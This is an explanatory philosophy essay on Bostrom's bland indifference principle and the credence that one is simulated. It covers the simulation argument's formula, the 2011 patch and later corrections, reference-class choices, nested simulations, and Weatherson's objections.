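# Bostrom's bland indifference principle and the credence that one is simulated

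## What the principle says and why Bostrom holds it

The bland indifference principle is a rule about how confident a person should be of living in a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it as one step in his simulation argument, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003; printed in the *Philosophical Quarterly* as *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*). Roughly, if ninety per cent of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we know nothing else that bears on which group we belong to, we should be ninety per cent confident that we live in one. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and measure it from 0, certainty that a claim is false, to 1, certainty that it is true.

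Hardly anyone would question such a rule if it concerned blood types. In the simulation argument, though, Bostrom uses it to move from a claim about how many simulated people there are to a claim about the reader, and some philosophers who accept his argument up to that point reject this step.

### The argument around the principle

Bostrom begins by assuming substrate-independence, the view in the philosophy of mind that conscious experience does not require a brain made of living cells, and that a computer running a suitable program could have it too. He needs only a modest version of this view, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, say down to the individual synapse, would in fact produce experience. He takes this as given, so a reader who rejects it need not accept the rest of his argument.

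Next come some estimates of computing power. A posthuman civilization, in Bostrom's usage, is one that has acquired most of the technologies that we can already show to be consistent with physical law. He borrows a rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. For the human brain he cites estimates from 10^14 operations per second, extrapolated from the cost of reproducing what a piece of the retina does, up to 10^17, which comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. The surroundings add little to the bill, because simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked. Allowing for 100 billion people who live 50 years each, Bostrom arrives at 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the entire mental history of humankind. He calls a simulation of that history an ancestor-simulation. The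 planet-sized computer could run one in a second with about a millionth of its power. (His factors actually multiply to some fifteen times the range he gives. The machine would then need fifteen millionths of its power, which is no comfort to anyone who hoped that the cost would rule the thing out.)

The rest is counting. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level technological civilizations that survive to become posthuman. Let f_I be the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the means, and N_I the average number that such an interested civilization runs. Finally, let f_sim be the fraction of all people with human-type experiences, past, present and future, who live in simulations. If a civilization has on average H people before it becomes posthuman, and each ancestor-simulation contains the same number, then for every H people outside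 simulations there are f_P × f_I × N_I × H people inside them. H cancels, and what remains is

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Bostrom first published the formula in this form. In 2011, he and Marcin Kulczycki reported an error in the counting and offered two repairs that they said preserved the conclusion.

Suppose that one civilization in ten gets through (f_P = 0.1), that one in a hundred of those cares to run ancestor-simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that each of these runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000). The product is 1,000, and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. With the same N_I, the simulated share falls to one half only when f_P × f_I drops to one in a million. Since a posthuman civilization could afford vastly more than a million runs, Bostrom concludes that at least one of the following must be true:

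1. Almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman (f_P is close to 0).
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations (f_I is close to 0).
3. Almost all people with human-type experiences live in simulations (f_sim is close to 1).

### From the population to oneself

The third proposition is about a population. It would be true or false whoever happened to be reading it, and nothing about the reader follows from it by logic alone unless f_sim is exactly 1. A belief about which member of the population one is belongs to another kind, which philosophers call self-locating belief, and Bostrom needs a rule to connect the two. His rule is

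Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

SIM is the hypothesis that I am a simulated person. The expression on the left is the conditional credence one should have in SIM, supposing that the simulated fraction is x. The rule applies only when one has no information suggesting that one's own experiences are more or less likely than other human-type experiences to belong to a simulated person.

Some information would break the proviso. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) gives the example of a window that pops up in front of you with the message that you are living in a simulation. The fraction of people who are simulated would then hardly matter. A subtler example concerns the very famous. Simulators might be more interested in world-historical figures than in everyone else, and might run many partial simulations in which only those figures are conscious. Such a figure may therefore have a reason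 for suspicion that the rest of us lack. Brian Weatherson, an early critic, raised the possibility that ordinary seeing and touching count as evidence that we are not simulated.

Birch notes in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism* that the case for the rule is separate from the case for the three propositions. One can accept either without the other. This is easy to miss because Bostrom's abstract states the third proposition as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", not as the claim that f_sim is close to 1. The rule is supposed to connect the two, but David Chalmers points out in *Online Appendices for Reality+* that the abstract's three-way conclusion does not strictly follow. Suppose that nearly everyone lives in a simulation but nobody has any idea of it. The claim about the population is then true, yet people who don't know the fraction need not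 be confident that they are simulated. Chalmers argues that we should instead be highly confident that either something prevents simulated people from becoming the majority or we are among them.

Bostrom distinguishes the case in which every mind in the count has exactly the same experiences and information as one's own from the case in which the minds are merely of the human kind and live different lives. The rule looks most secure for exact duplicates, since no memory or sensation could distinguish one from another. But the argument must also cover the second case, because nothing in the formula for f_sim shows that any simulated person has precisely my experiences. Weatherson noted in a 2004 blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, that a class restricted to exact matches may contain no simulated mind at all. So Bostrom maintains that the rule also holds for minds of the same general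 kind, as long as the proviso holds.

Chalmers extends the argument from my exact duplicates to humanlike people in general. If simulated people made up a larger share of the duplicates than of the wider class, something in my experience would be a sign of being simulated. But Chalmers defines "humanlike" so that everyone in the class shares whatever signs my experience contains for or against being simulated. The expected fraction of simulated people must therefore be the same in both groups. The derivation depends heavily on how "humanlike" is defined.

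### Three arguments for the principle

Bostrom's main support is an analogy with genetics. Suppose that 60 per cent of the population carry a certain sequence, S, in their "junk DNA", the part of the genome with no known function. S has no effects that anyone could notice without a gene test, and no known correlation with anything observable. If you have never taken the test, your credence that you carry S should surely be 60 per cent. The example is strong because it does not involve duplicates. People who carry S differ from those who do not in their memories, tastes, looks and everything else, as all people do. The answer is still 60 per cent, because none of these differences has any known link to S. Bostrom then replaces carrying S with living in a simulation and claims that the same reasoning applies.

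The rule fixes one's credence on the supposition that the fraction of people who are simulated is x, and leaves open how anyone would find x. So it is no objection that nobody can count simulated people, while geneticists can measure how common a sequence is. A more serious worry is whether living in a simulation resembles carrying S. Inert DNA doesn't affect what its owner sees or knows. If living in a simulation affects what evidence a person has, the analogy fails in the respect Bostrom needs.

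His second argument is about bets. Suppose everyone who ever lives bets on whether they are in a simulation, and 99.9 per cent of them are. If they all follow the principle and bet that they are simulated, 99.9 per cent win, whereas only 0.1 per cent win if they all bet the other way. Bostrom concludes only that following the principle seems better, but a small extension yields the exact credence. Suppose each person buys, at price p, a ticket that pays 1 if its holder is simulated. If a fraction x of n people are simulated, the population spends np and gets back nx. They break even as a group only at p = x, which is the credence the principle prescribes.

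In his FAQ, Bostrom uses the same reasoning to answer the objection that we might simply be an early generation, living before anyone has built the simulations. The podcaster Joe Rogan pressed this objection on him at length in 2019. Bostrom agrees that we might be early, but replies that f_sim includes people of all times, and none of them, simulated or not, can tell which generation they are in, so if they all guess that they came early, almost all of them will be wrong.

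Bostrom sensibly makes the betting argument conditional on betting odds providing some guide to rational belief. The argument directly establishes only which betting policy does best for a whole population that adopts it. A person who believed he had evidence the others lacked would bet on that evidence, however the others fared. So the argument works for people who already satisfy the principle's proviso that they have no such evidence, but it cannot establish that we are such people.

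The third argument considers a series of possible worlds in which the simulated share of the population rises from 98 per cent to 99, 99.9 and then 99.9999 per cent. At the end of the series everybody lives in a simulation, so anyone can deduce that they do, without a principle of indifference. It would be very strange for a person's credence to stay near zero through the whole series and then jump to 1 when no unsimulated people were left. Bostrom thinks it plausible that credence should rise towards certainty as the fraction does. He made the same point in a 2011 response to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who published it on his blog.

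On its own, this argument supports only a claim weaker than the principle, that credence should approach 1 as x does. Many rules satisfy that. Someone who always set credence equal to x squared would be only 25 per cent confident of being simulated in a world where half the people were, but would still be certain when x = 1. The simulation argument's startling conclusion, however, applies only when x is close to 1, where the two rules barely differ. For x = 0.999, the squared rule gives 0.998. A critic who wants to stay confident of being unsimulated when x = 0.999 needs a rule on which credence jumps suddenly or climbs extremely steeply near x = 1, and a reason for adopting it.

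### Bertrand's paradox and the doomsday argument

Principles of indifference have a poor reputation, and Bostrom chose the word "bland" to set his apart. The classical principle, which philosophers associate with Laplace, is to spread one's credence equally over the possibilities whenever one has no reason to favour any of them. The nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that the result can depend on how one describes the possibilities. He used chords of a circle, but cubes make an easier example. Suppose all you know is that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If you spread your credence evenly over the length of the side, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less is 1/2. But you are equally ignorant about the area of a face, which may be up to one square metre. A half-metre cube has a face of a quarter of a square metre,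 so spreading your credence evenly over area gives a probability of 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8.

Bostrom's principle avoids this because he restricts it to hypotheses about which observer one is. People come in whole units, so once it is settled whom to count, redescribing them does not change what proportion live in simulations. But a different choice of reference class, the set of observers among whom one counts oneself, can give a different fraction. The principle also does not require anyone to be indifferent about what the world is like. A person can follow it and still think it overwhelmingly likely that f_sim is tiny, or that it is close to 1.

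Bostrom also wants to prevent a comparison with the doomsday argument, which purports to show that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise expect. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, Bostrom explains the argument with two urns. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A coin toss decides which urn you get, and you draw ball number 7. That draw was 100,000 times more likely from the small urn, so you should be almost sure that you have it. The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose that, on the ordinary evidence about wars and asteroids, you give a 10 per cent chance that there will only ever be 200 billion humans, and a 90 per cent chance that there will be 200 trillion. You are roughly the 100 billionth human to be born.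 If you were a random draw from all humans, that rank would be a thousand times more likely in the smaller population. The odds of 1 to 9 become 1,000 to 9, and your credence in early extinction rises from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent.

The critical premise is what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption: one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class. It looks harmless in some settings. Bostrom gives Carroll the example of a hundred people in a hundred cubicles, ten painted red on the outside and ninety painted blue. An occupant who cannot see the paint should have a credence of 0.1 that their cubicle is red. The bland principle applies the same reasoning to simulated people. The doomsday argument goes much further, since it has us reason as random samples from all of human history *even though we know* that we live in the early twenty-first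 century. It also uses one's own position in that history to revise one's estimate of how many humans will ever live, whereas the bland principle takes the fraction of simulated people as given and fixes only one's credence about oneself.

Bostrom doubts that the doomsday argument is sound, and he has given some of the best reasons to be uneasy about its premise. In one of his thought experiments, Adam and Eve believe that if they sleep together there is a one in ten chance of a child, and that any child will lead to billions of descendants, which they want to avoid. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if billions of people followed, Adam and Eve would be in an extremely unusual position as the first two, so they will almost certainly not have a child. The self-sampling assumption, applied to all humans, appears to support the serpent's reasoning. The bland principle does not, because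 Adam knows which human he is.

So a person can reject the doomsday argument and keep the bland principle. Bostrom regards it as a trivial special case of the stronger principle he defended in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), and a counterexample to a strong principle need not refute a weaker one that follows from it. But a reader who gives up the stronger principle loses that book's defence of the weaker one, and is left with the arguments from the gene, the bets and the rising series.

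### How confident Bostrom is that we are simulated

Nobody knows what f_sim is, so the principle, being conditional, does not by itself give anyone a credence in SIM. To get one, take each value that f_sim might have, multiply the credence in SIM given that value by the credence that the value is correct, and add up the results:

Cr(SIM) = Σ Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) × Cr(f_sim = x) = Σ x × Cr(f_sim = x)

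The first step is ordinary probability theory. The second substitutes x for the conditional credence, which the principle permits if the proviso holds for every value in the sum. The right-hand side is the average of the possible values of f_sim, weighted by how likely one thinks each is, so one's credence in being a simulated person should equal the expected value of the simulated fraction. Chalmers states this result explicitly. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, an early draft of the paper, equated the probability of living in a simulation with the "expected fraction" of observers who do, and justified this in a single sentence.

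Suppose someone has a credence of one third that f_sim is 0.999 and two thirds that it is 0.001. Under the principle, their credence in SIM should be 0.333 plus a little under 0.001, or about one third. Nearly all of it comes from the first possibility. When the fraction is almost certainly either very high or very low, one's credence in SIM is approximately one's credence that the fraction is very high.

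In 2003, Bostrom wrote that, given our ignorance, it seemed sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly between the three propositions, which leaves about a third for the proposition that almost everyone is simulated. Many readers have nevertheless taken him to argue that we probably live in a simulation, and Carroll introduces the argument to his listeners in those terms. When the philosopher Anthony Brueckner read him similarly, Bostrom corrected him in *The Simulation Argument* (2009): "I believe that we are probably not simulated." This is consistent with the earlier paper, since a third is less than a half. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports a figure of around 20 per cent from one of Bostrom's 2005 publications.

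He has since become reluctant to give a number. When Carroll asked him directly, he said he tended to "punt" on the question. In the 2025 FAQ he assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to be more exact, partly because a figure would suggest precision he does not have. He adds that people often accept his argument and then say it is obvious which of the three propositions is true. They disagree about which one, and he suspects that many of them, if not all, are overconfident.

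## Which observers are counted, and the 2011 correction

Any credence in SIM has to be derived from f_sim, and the published formula for f_sim contained a mistake for eight years. Bostrom himself, with Kulczycki, reported it in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). The formula assumes that H, the number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman, is the same for every civilization, so H cancels. But a civilization that runs ancestor-simulations repeats only its own history. If the civilizations that run them have had small populations, their simulations are small too, and one large civilization that runs none can have more people than all those simulations combined.

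Suppose there are only two civilizations. One dies out after 1,000 billion people have lived in it. The other becomes posthuman after 10 billion and runs 10 simulations of its history. Half of all civilizations become posthuman (f_P = 1/2), all of those run simulations (f_I = 1), and they average 10 each (N_I = 10). The product f_P × f_I × N_I is 5, so the formula gives 5/6, or 83 per cent. But there are 100 billion simulated people and 1,010 billion others, so the true fraction is 100/1,110, or about 9 per cent.

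With more lopsided numbers, all three of Bostrom's propositions can be false together. Suppose 99 civilizations become posthuman after 10 billion people each and run 1,000 simulations apiece, while one civilization of 100 million billion people dies out. Then 99 per cent of civilizations become posthuman and all of those run simulations, but only about 1 per cent of people are simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give a similar example, which refutes the argument in its original form.

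The correction does not change the bland indifference principle. Someone who learned that 9 per cent of people were simulated, and knew nothing else relevant, should still have a credence of 0.09 that they are simulated. Anyone who relied on the formula would have applied the same principle to an incorrect percentage.

### The first patch

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs and think either is enough. The first is to assume that civilizations that never run many simulations are not astronomically larger, on average, than those that do. They suggest a factor of a million as the limit.

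Let s be the number of civilizations that run at least N ancestor-simulations each, and n the number of all other civilizations. Let H_s and H_n be the average populations of the two groups before any posthuman stage. Then

simulated people ≥ N × s × H_s

unsimulated people = s × H_s + n × H_n

Now suppose that f_sim is below 99 per cent. There are then fewer than 99 simulated people for each unsimulated one, so N × s × H_s is less than 99 × (s × H_s + n × H_n). By assumption H_n is at most 1,000,000 × H_s. Putting that in, H_s cancels, this time legitimately, and

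n / s > (N/99 − 1) / 1,000,000

If N is a trillion, the right-hand side is about 10,101, so for every civilization that simulates on this scale there must be more than 10,000 that do not.

Some of the civilizations that don't simulate on this scale never became posthuman, and others did but abstained. If there are at least 99 abstainers for each simulating civilization, then at most 1 per cent of posthuman civilizations simulate on this scale, which is Bostrom's second proposition. If there are fewer than 99, then for each simulating civilization more than 10,000 never became posthuman and fewer than 100 did, so over 99 per cent of civilizations never become posthuman, which is the first proposition. So either f_sim is at least 99 per cent or one of the first two propositions holds.

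The added assumption looks mild. About 100 billion humans have been born. If simulating civilizations rarely have far fewer people than that, non-simulating civilizations would need to average more than 100 million billion people for the assumption to fail. At 20 billion people per generation, this would take five million generations, or about 100 million years, and Bostrom and Kulczycki expect a species like ours to have died out or become posthuman long before then. But their estimate is for a single planet. A civilization that filled thousands of planets without ever learning to build the computers needed for simulations would reach that total much sooner. That combination would be odd, but nobody has evidence about how often it occurs.

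In *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, Wehr (2017) found an error in this patch while translating it into formal logic. The main text of the 2011 paper gives a limit of one million on the ratio of H_n to H_s, but the proof in its appendix uses a limit of N/1,000,000. The two agree only if N is a trillion. If N is a million, the appendix requires that non-simulating civilizations be no larger on average than simulating ones, a much stronger assumption than the one in the main text. Wehr calculates that, with the main text's limit and thresholds of 99 per cent throughout, N must exceed 989,901,000,099.

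He is right about this, and the derivation above uses a trillion for that reason. The disjunction still holds, but its second proposition changes. "Interested in running ancestor-simulations" must now mean interested in running about a trillion of them, so a civilization that had simulated its entire past a billion times would count as uninterested. It is much easier to believe that almost all posthuman civilizations are uninterested in this sense. Wehr complains that vague words such as "significant number" hide this change from the reader.

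On Bostrom's figures, with the arithmetic corrected, one planet-sized machine at full power could run a trillion ancestor-simulations in about half a year, so computing power isn't the obstacle. It is harder to see why anyone would run that many, since a historian might want a thousand runs but have no use for a trillion. By Wehr's formula, the threshold falls to 990,000 simulations if non-simulating civilizations are no larger on average than the others. It falls to 200 if one also settles for "more people are simulated than not" and weakens the second proposition to say that more than half of posthuman civilizations abstain from running ancestor-simulations. Wehr suspects that most posthuman civilizations would not run even 200, because of the effort of building such a simulation and the cruelty of re-enacting history with conscious people. That is a reason to accept the second proposition,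 rather than an objection to the mathematics.

### The second patch

The other repair changes who counts. We may not know whether our world is simulated, but we know roughly where we stand within its history. We live after an industrial revolution, for instance, and within decades of the first fast computer chips. Bostrom and Kulczycki make this exact with what they call a *computer age birth rank*. The person born closest in time to the creation of the first processor to run at one megahertz has rank 1, the next closest has rank 2, and so on. Suppose that my rank is 1 billion, and call anyone of whom this is true an E-observer. The patch is to count only E-observers, on three conditions:

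1. A substantial fraction of the histories that lead to many simulations contain an E-observer.
2. Among histories that contain any E-observers, those that do not lead to many simulations do not have vastly more of them on average than those that do.
3. Nothing else we know gives us good reason to think that we are unsimulated.

The first condition is plausible because a civilization that will one day run ancestor-simulations presumably builds a one-megahertz processor on the way and has at least a billion births. The second holds automatically, since only one person in each history can have a rank of exactly 1 billion, however many people the civilization has. In the example of the two civilizations, if both got as far as the processor, the large one contributes one person and the small one contributes one outside its simulations and ten inside. Ten of the twelve E-observers are therefore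 simulated, or 83 per cent, which is the same figure the faulty formula gave.

So in this universe, 9 per cent of all people are simulated, and 83 per cent of people with my birth rank are. Someone who knew only that they were a person of the human kind should have a credence of 0.09 in being simulated. But I also know my birth rank, which bears on whether I am simulated, so the proviso of the original principle fails for the class of all people. I have to apply the principle to the narrower class of people with my rank, so my credence should be 0.83.

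Bostrom and Kulczycki know of nothing that violates the third condition, but they describe a hypothetical case that would. Suppose we had reason to think that civilizations always create their simulations within a year of building their first one-megahertz processor, and that they shut down any simulated world that does not create its own simulations within a few years of building one. We have had such processors for decades without simulating anybody. Most people in that position would be unsimulated, so our credence in SIM should fall.

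Wehr finds two errors in this patch as well. He first objects that a "substantial fraction" in condition 1 is not enough, because the fraction must be substantial compared with the corresponding fraction among non-simulating histories. This objection seems to me mistaken, or at most a request for numbers. If a tenth of simulating histories contain an E-observer, the proportion among non-simulating histories can be at most ten times higher, since no fraction exceeds 1. A factor of ten makes little difference when each simulating civilization runs a million simulations.

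His second objection is stronger. We know more about our civilization than the date of its first processors. It has nuclear arsenals and a changing climate, for example, and if such civilizations usually destroy themselves, few of them will ever have simulated copies. Wehr therefore wants E to include whatever we know that bears on our prospects of surviving and simulating. Condition 3 already allows for such evidence, but he is right that a birth rank alone does not capture it. The evidence would have to be very bad to make much difference, however. If one civilization in 10,000 with our problems survived to run a trillion simulations of its past, there would still be 100 million simulated histories of this sort for each unsimulated one.

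### People now and people at all times

Both patches count people across all of time. The online essay *A Problem for the Simulation Hypothesis* suggests that we should perhaps count only the people present at a single moment. Suppose that one person is now in room A and a thousand are in room B, and none of them can tell which room they are in. They should all guess B, since a thousand of the 1,001 will be right. This is true even if 100 trillion people have passed through room A in the past and only a billion through room B. But if everyone who was ever in either room later gathers in a third room and bets on which one they came through, they should bet on A.

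A posthuman civilization of 100 billion members could produce the same contrast by running simulations one after another, each with a billion inhabitants and each running a million times faster than the world outside. At any moment the unsimulated outnumber the simulated by 100 to 1, yet over time the simulated become the great majority. If the count at a moment is the right one, civilizations could survive and run vast numbers of simulations without anyone ever having reason to think they were simulated.

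Several readers of the essay answered, I think correctly, that the people in the rooms know what time it is, while simulated people don't know the time in the world outside. Our calendar gives only the date in our own world, and so does a computer age birth rank. Someone who doesn't know the outside time has to count everyone they might be, including people at other times.

The count at a moment also leaves out the difference in speed. In one year of outside time, a simulated population of a billion lives through a million years, or 10^15 person-years of experience, while the 100 billion people outside live through 10^11 person-years. The simulated people therefore have 10,000 times as much experience in total, even though they are a small minority at every instant.

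### Broad and narrow classes

Philosophers writing about the doomsday argument disagree about which reference class is correct, because different classes give contradictory results. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, treats the choice as a matter of convenience. In his example, if one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, and I know nothing relevant about myself except that I smoke, my credence that I will develop it should be 1/15. The class of smokers is useful here because someone has measured how often its members develop lung cancer, and I have little relevant evidence beyond my belonging to it.

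These two requirements conflict. If my father, also a smoker, died of lung cancer at forty, the class of smokers leaves out something important. I could use the class of smokers with such fathers, but perhaps nobody has figures for that. For simulations, the broadest class contains everyone with human-type experiences. Bostrom's estimates of computing power give some indication of how many of them might be simulated, but this class ignores much of what I know about my life and surroundings, and it is hard to say how much of that matters. At the other extreme, the class of people with exactly my evidence leaves nothing out, but it may contain no simulated people.

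Thomas provisionally takes the reference class to be people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. His approach avoids the contradictions because one must still account for whatever the class leaves out. A smoker who starts from 1/15 and then allows for his father's death should reach the same probability as if he had started from the narrower class.

Thomas stresses that how much the omitted evidence matters depends on the numbers. Suppose that there are a million simulated people for each unsimulated one in the broad class, and that an unsimulated person is a thousand times more likely than a simulated one to have the omitted evidence. The odds of being simulated then fall from a million to one to a thousand to one. With only ten simulated people for each unsimulated one, the same evidence would make it about 99 per cent likely that I was *not* simulated. This counting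 also assumes that the number of people is finite, as Thomas acknowledges, and as Bostrom and Kulczycki do too. In an infinite universe, the simulated fraction may have no definite value.

### Simulations that we run ourselves

If we or our descendants run simulations, we know that we are not in them, because they are inside our world and come after us. This seems to remove most of the simulated people from the class, so it is unclear why their number should affect our credence. Crawford (2013) argues more generally, in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, that evidence of simulated people is no reason to think that I am one of them.

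Part of the answer is that every civilization that runs simulations knows the same thing about its own simulations, so this knowledge can't distinguish simulated civilizations from unsimulated ones. We do not know whether our whole world is a simulation that somebody else is running. Simulations in our world are only indirect evidence about this, because they can only suggest what other civilizations do, and only if any world outside ours resembles ours.

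Bostrom thinks the indirect evidence would be powerful. In a 2006 article he wrote that if we were about to switch on our own ancestor-simulations, this would be "very strong evidence against the first two propositions", leaving only the third. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, quotes this with approval and concludes that anyone about to create ancestor-simulations should think they are already in one.

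Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, accepts the simulation argument but, as Thomas reports, points out that most simulated worlds probably do not contain many simulations of their own. Thomas gives the example of an unsimulated world that runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more that run none. Of the 10,101 worlds in total, 10,000 (99 per cent) contain no simulations. Finding simulations in one's own world is therefore some evidence that it is near the top of the hierarchy.

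Finding simulations in one's own world does little to show that one is not simulated, because 100 of the 101 worlds that contain simulations are themselves simulated. If all the worlds have equal populations, an inhabitant who knew the whole arrangement would start with odds of 10,100 to 1 in favour of being simulated. Finding simulations would reduce those odds to 100 to 1, but the credence would fall only from 99.99 to 99 per cent.

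The effect on someone who does not know the arrangement depends on what they thought possible beforehand. Suppose they divide their credence equally between Thomas's arrangement and a universe in which nobody ever runs a simulation. Before the discovery, the bland principle gives them a credence of about 50 per cent in being simulated. The discovery rules out the universe without simulations, which raises their credence to 99 per cent, much as Bostrom and Greene would expect.

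Now suppose that they instead divide their credence between Thomas's arrangement and one in which the 100 simulated worlds never run any simulations. They begin with a credence of 99.5 per cent that they are simulated, and then discover that their own world contains simulations. About one world in a hundred does in either arrangement, so the discovery hardly favours one over the other. But in the second arrangement the only such world is the unsimulated one, so their credence that they are simulated drops to about 50 per cent.

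So there is no general answer to what the discovery of simulations would show. Thomas reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He imagines finding a secret laboratory that runs quadrillions of simulated worlds, and points out that this strongly supports SIM only if a simulated person is much more likely to make such a find than an unsimulated one, which he sees no reason to think. Changing the reference class doesn't help either. The original class leaves out a relevant discovery, and a class narrowed to people who have made that discovery need not contain a higher proportion of simulated people. Thomas allows that the conclusion may be different if the laboratory's simulations contain exact duplicates of oneself.

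Bostrom's claim concerns people who are *about to* run simulations, and it matters whether they have already succeeded. Every nested simulation runs on the computers of the unsimulated world, whose capacity is limited. Greene argues that the simplest way for simulators to protect that capacity is to shut down any simulated world that starts to run simulations of its own. His example is Margaret, a computer scientist whose program will run millions of simulations of her past life and will end any in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run the program. Before she decides, she should think that she is almost certainly simulated, unless the original Margaret would fail to finish the program or decline to use it. If she is simulated and runs it, she dies, so a Margaret who runs it and survives can conclude that she is the original.

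Harris argues along these lines that successfully running a simulation can be evidence against SIM. Success is evidence against being in a simulation that prevents further simulations, but not against being in one that allows them. Harris calls this evidence "evidentially equivocal" if there is no reason to think one kind more likely than the other. He thinks the first kind is more likely, because simulators at every level have reason to stop the simulations below them from multiplying.

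Harris uses the same danger to argue for Bostrom's second proposition. Any civilization that might be simulated risks its own existence by creating simulations, so posthuman civilizations will probably refrain. Bostrom replies that they would have to refrain almost without exception. Because a single civilization can run a trillion simulations, most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of civilizations cared more about simulating than about the risk, or if a few of their members went ahead regardless.

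## Whether our own evidence tells us that we are not simulated

The bland principle applies only to people who have no evidence about whether they are simulated, and counting how many people are simulated cannot show that we lack such evidence. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) accepts almost all the rest of Bostrom's argument. He thinks simulated people will probably far outnumber everyone else, but denies that we must therefore each think we are probably simulated.

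### Four readings of the principle

Bostrom defends his principle with examples about other properties, such as carrying an inert stretch of DNA. Weatherson therefore takes him to rely on a general rule that if a fraction x of humanlike people have some property, one's credence that one has it should be x. To find out what this rule could mean, Weatherson applies it to Rat, a perfectly rational person who is otherwise much like you or me.

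On the simplest reading, the rule governs Rat's present credences and covers every property. Read this way, the rule is plainly false, as Bostrom agrees, because Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she does.

A second reading limits the rule to properties that Rat does not know whether she has. Weatherson refutes it with an invented word. Suppose that last night Rat stubbed her toe while drinking vodka in a rocking chair, watching baseball, listening to Go-Betweens bootlegs and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Call anyone who has had an experience almost exactly like that a C. Rat knows that she is a C, and that hardly anyone else is. Using "human" for people who are not simulated, Weatherson then defines a new term:

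A *suman* is a human who is a C, or a simulated person who is not a C.

Because there are so few Cs, the sumans are almost the same people as the simulated. If more than 90 per cent of people are simulated, more than 85 per cent are sumans. Rat does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman either, and the rule applies to both properties. Under the rule, her credence must be above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman.

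Given these two credences, Rat's credence that she is not simulated must be below 0.1, and her credence that she is not a suman must be below 0.15. She must therefore be more than 75 per cent confident that she is a simulated suman. A simulated suman is by definition not a C, so her credence that she is a C must be below 0.25. But she remembers the toe perfectly well, so the rule is false on this reading.

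Weatherson's third reading excludes any property if Rat knows which more specific form of it she would have. This rules out being a suman, because Rat knows that if she is a suman, she is one of the human ones. But she also knows that if she is simulated, she is a simulated C. The restriction therefore excludes being simulated as well, and the rule no longer supports Bostrom's principle.

Weatherson thinks that every purely formal restriction will fail like this, for a reason the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave in the 1950s. A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect the emeralds that miners first dig up in 2101 to be green rather than grue. Logical form cannot explain this preference, because we can define "green" in terms of "grue" and a matching word for the opposite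 case as easily as we can define "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue". The same is true of "human". If a *him* is a simulated C or a human who is not a C, then a human is a suman who is a C or a him who is not.

On the fourth reading, the rule governs the credences Rat should have before she considers any evidence about herself. Weatherson finds this version reasonable and thinks it may be what Bostrom had in mind. But it implies nothing about Rat's present credences without the further premise that all her evidence is probabilistically independent of SIM, meaning that she is just as likely to have this evidence if she is simulated as if she is not.

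Weatherson doubts this premise for several reasons. Even if each item of her evidence is independent of SIM, all of it together may not be. When two fair coins are tossed, neither the fact that the first landed heads nor the fact that the second did is evidence that they match, but together these facts prove it. He also suspects that the premise rests on a fallacy. We have no reason to think that Rat's evening was more likely for a human than for a simulated person, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it was equally likely for both. The same reasoning would let us conclude that the evening was equally likely for sumans and hims, which contradicts the first conclusion. His most serious doubt, which needs separate treatment, is about what evidence is.

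### Bostrom's answer to the suman example

Bostrom replied in 2005 that he had always meant his principle to constrain credence before other evidence is added. Similarly, if all you know about an urn is that 90 per cent of its balls are black, your credence that you have drawn a black one should be 0.9. If you then notice that your ball is heavy, and black balls are usually light, your credence should change, but 0.9 was correct given what you knew before.

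Suppose Rat knows that f_sim is 0.9. Before she considers her evening, her credence in being simulated is 0.9, and her credence in being a suman is about the same. Then she takes into account that she is a C. A C is a suman if and only if she is human, so Rat's credence in being a suman drops to 0.1, while her credence in SIM stays at 0.9. She is certain that she is a C throughout this second stage, and her credences are coherent.

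This removes the contradiction, but Weatherson can ask why the credence in SIM should stay fixed while the credence in being a suman changes, and not the reverse. For Rat's credence in being a suman to remain at 0.9, stubbing her toe would have to make her 90 per cent confident that she is human. Her odds would have to go from 9 to 1 in favour of being simulated to 9 to 1 against. That would require an evening like hers to be 81 times as likely for a human as for a simulated person, and nobody has suggested why it would be.

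Weatherson considers the suggestion that being human is a natural property and being a suman is a contrived one. He answers that this gets Goodman's lesson backwards, because evidence ought to affect our confidence in natural hypotheses most of all. His point is fair for Goodman's example of emeralds, but evidence changes our confidence in a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes that evidence more or less likely, and a natural hypothesis may have no bearing on whether someone stubs a toe.

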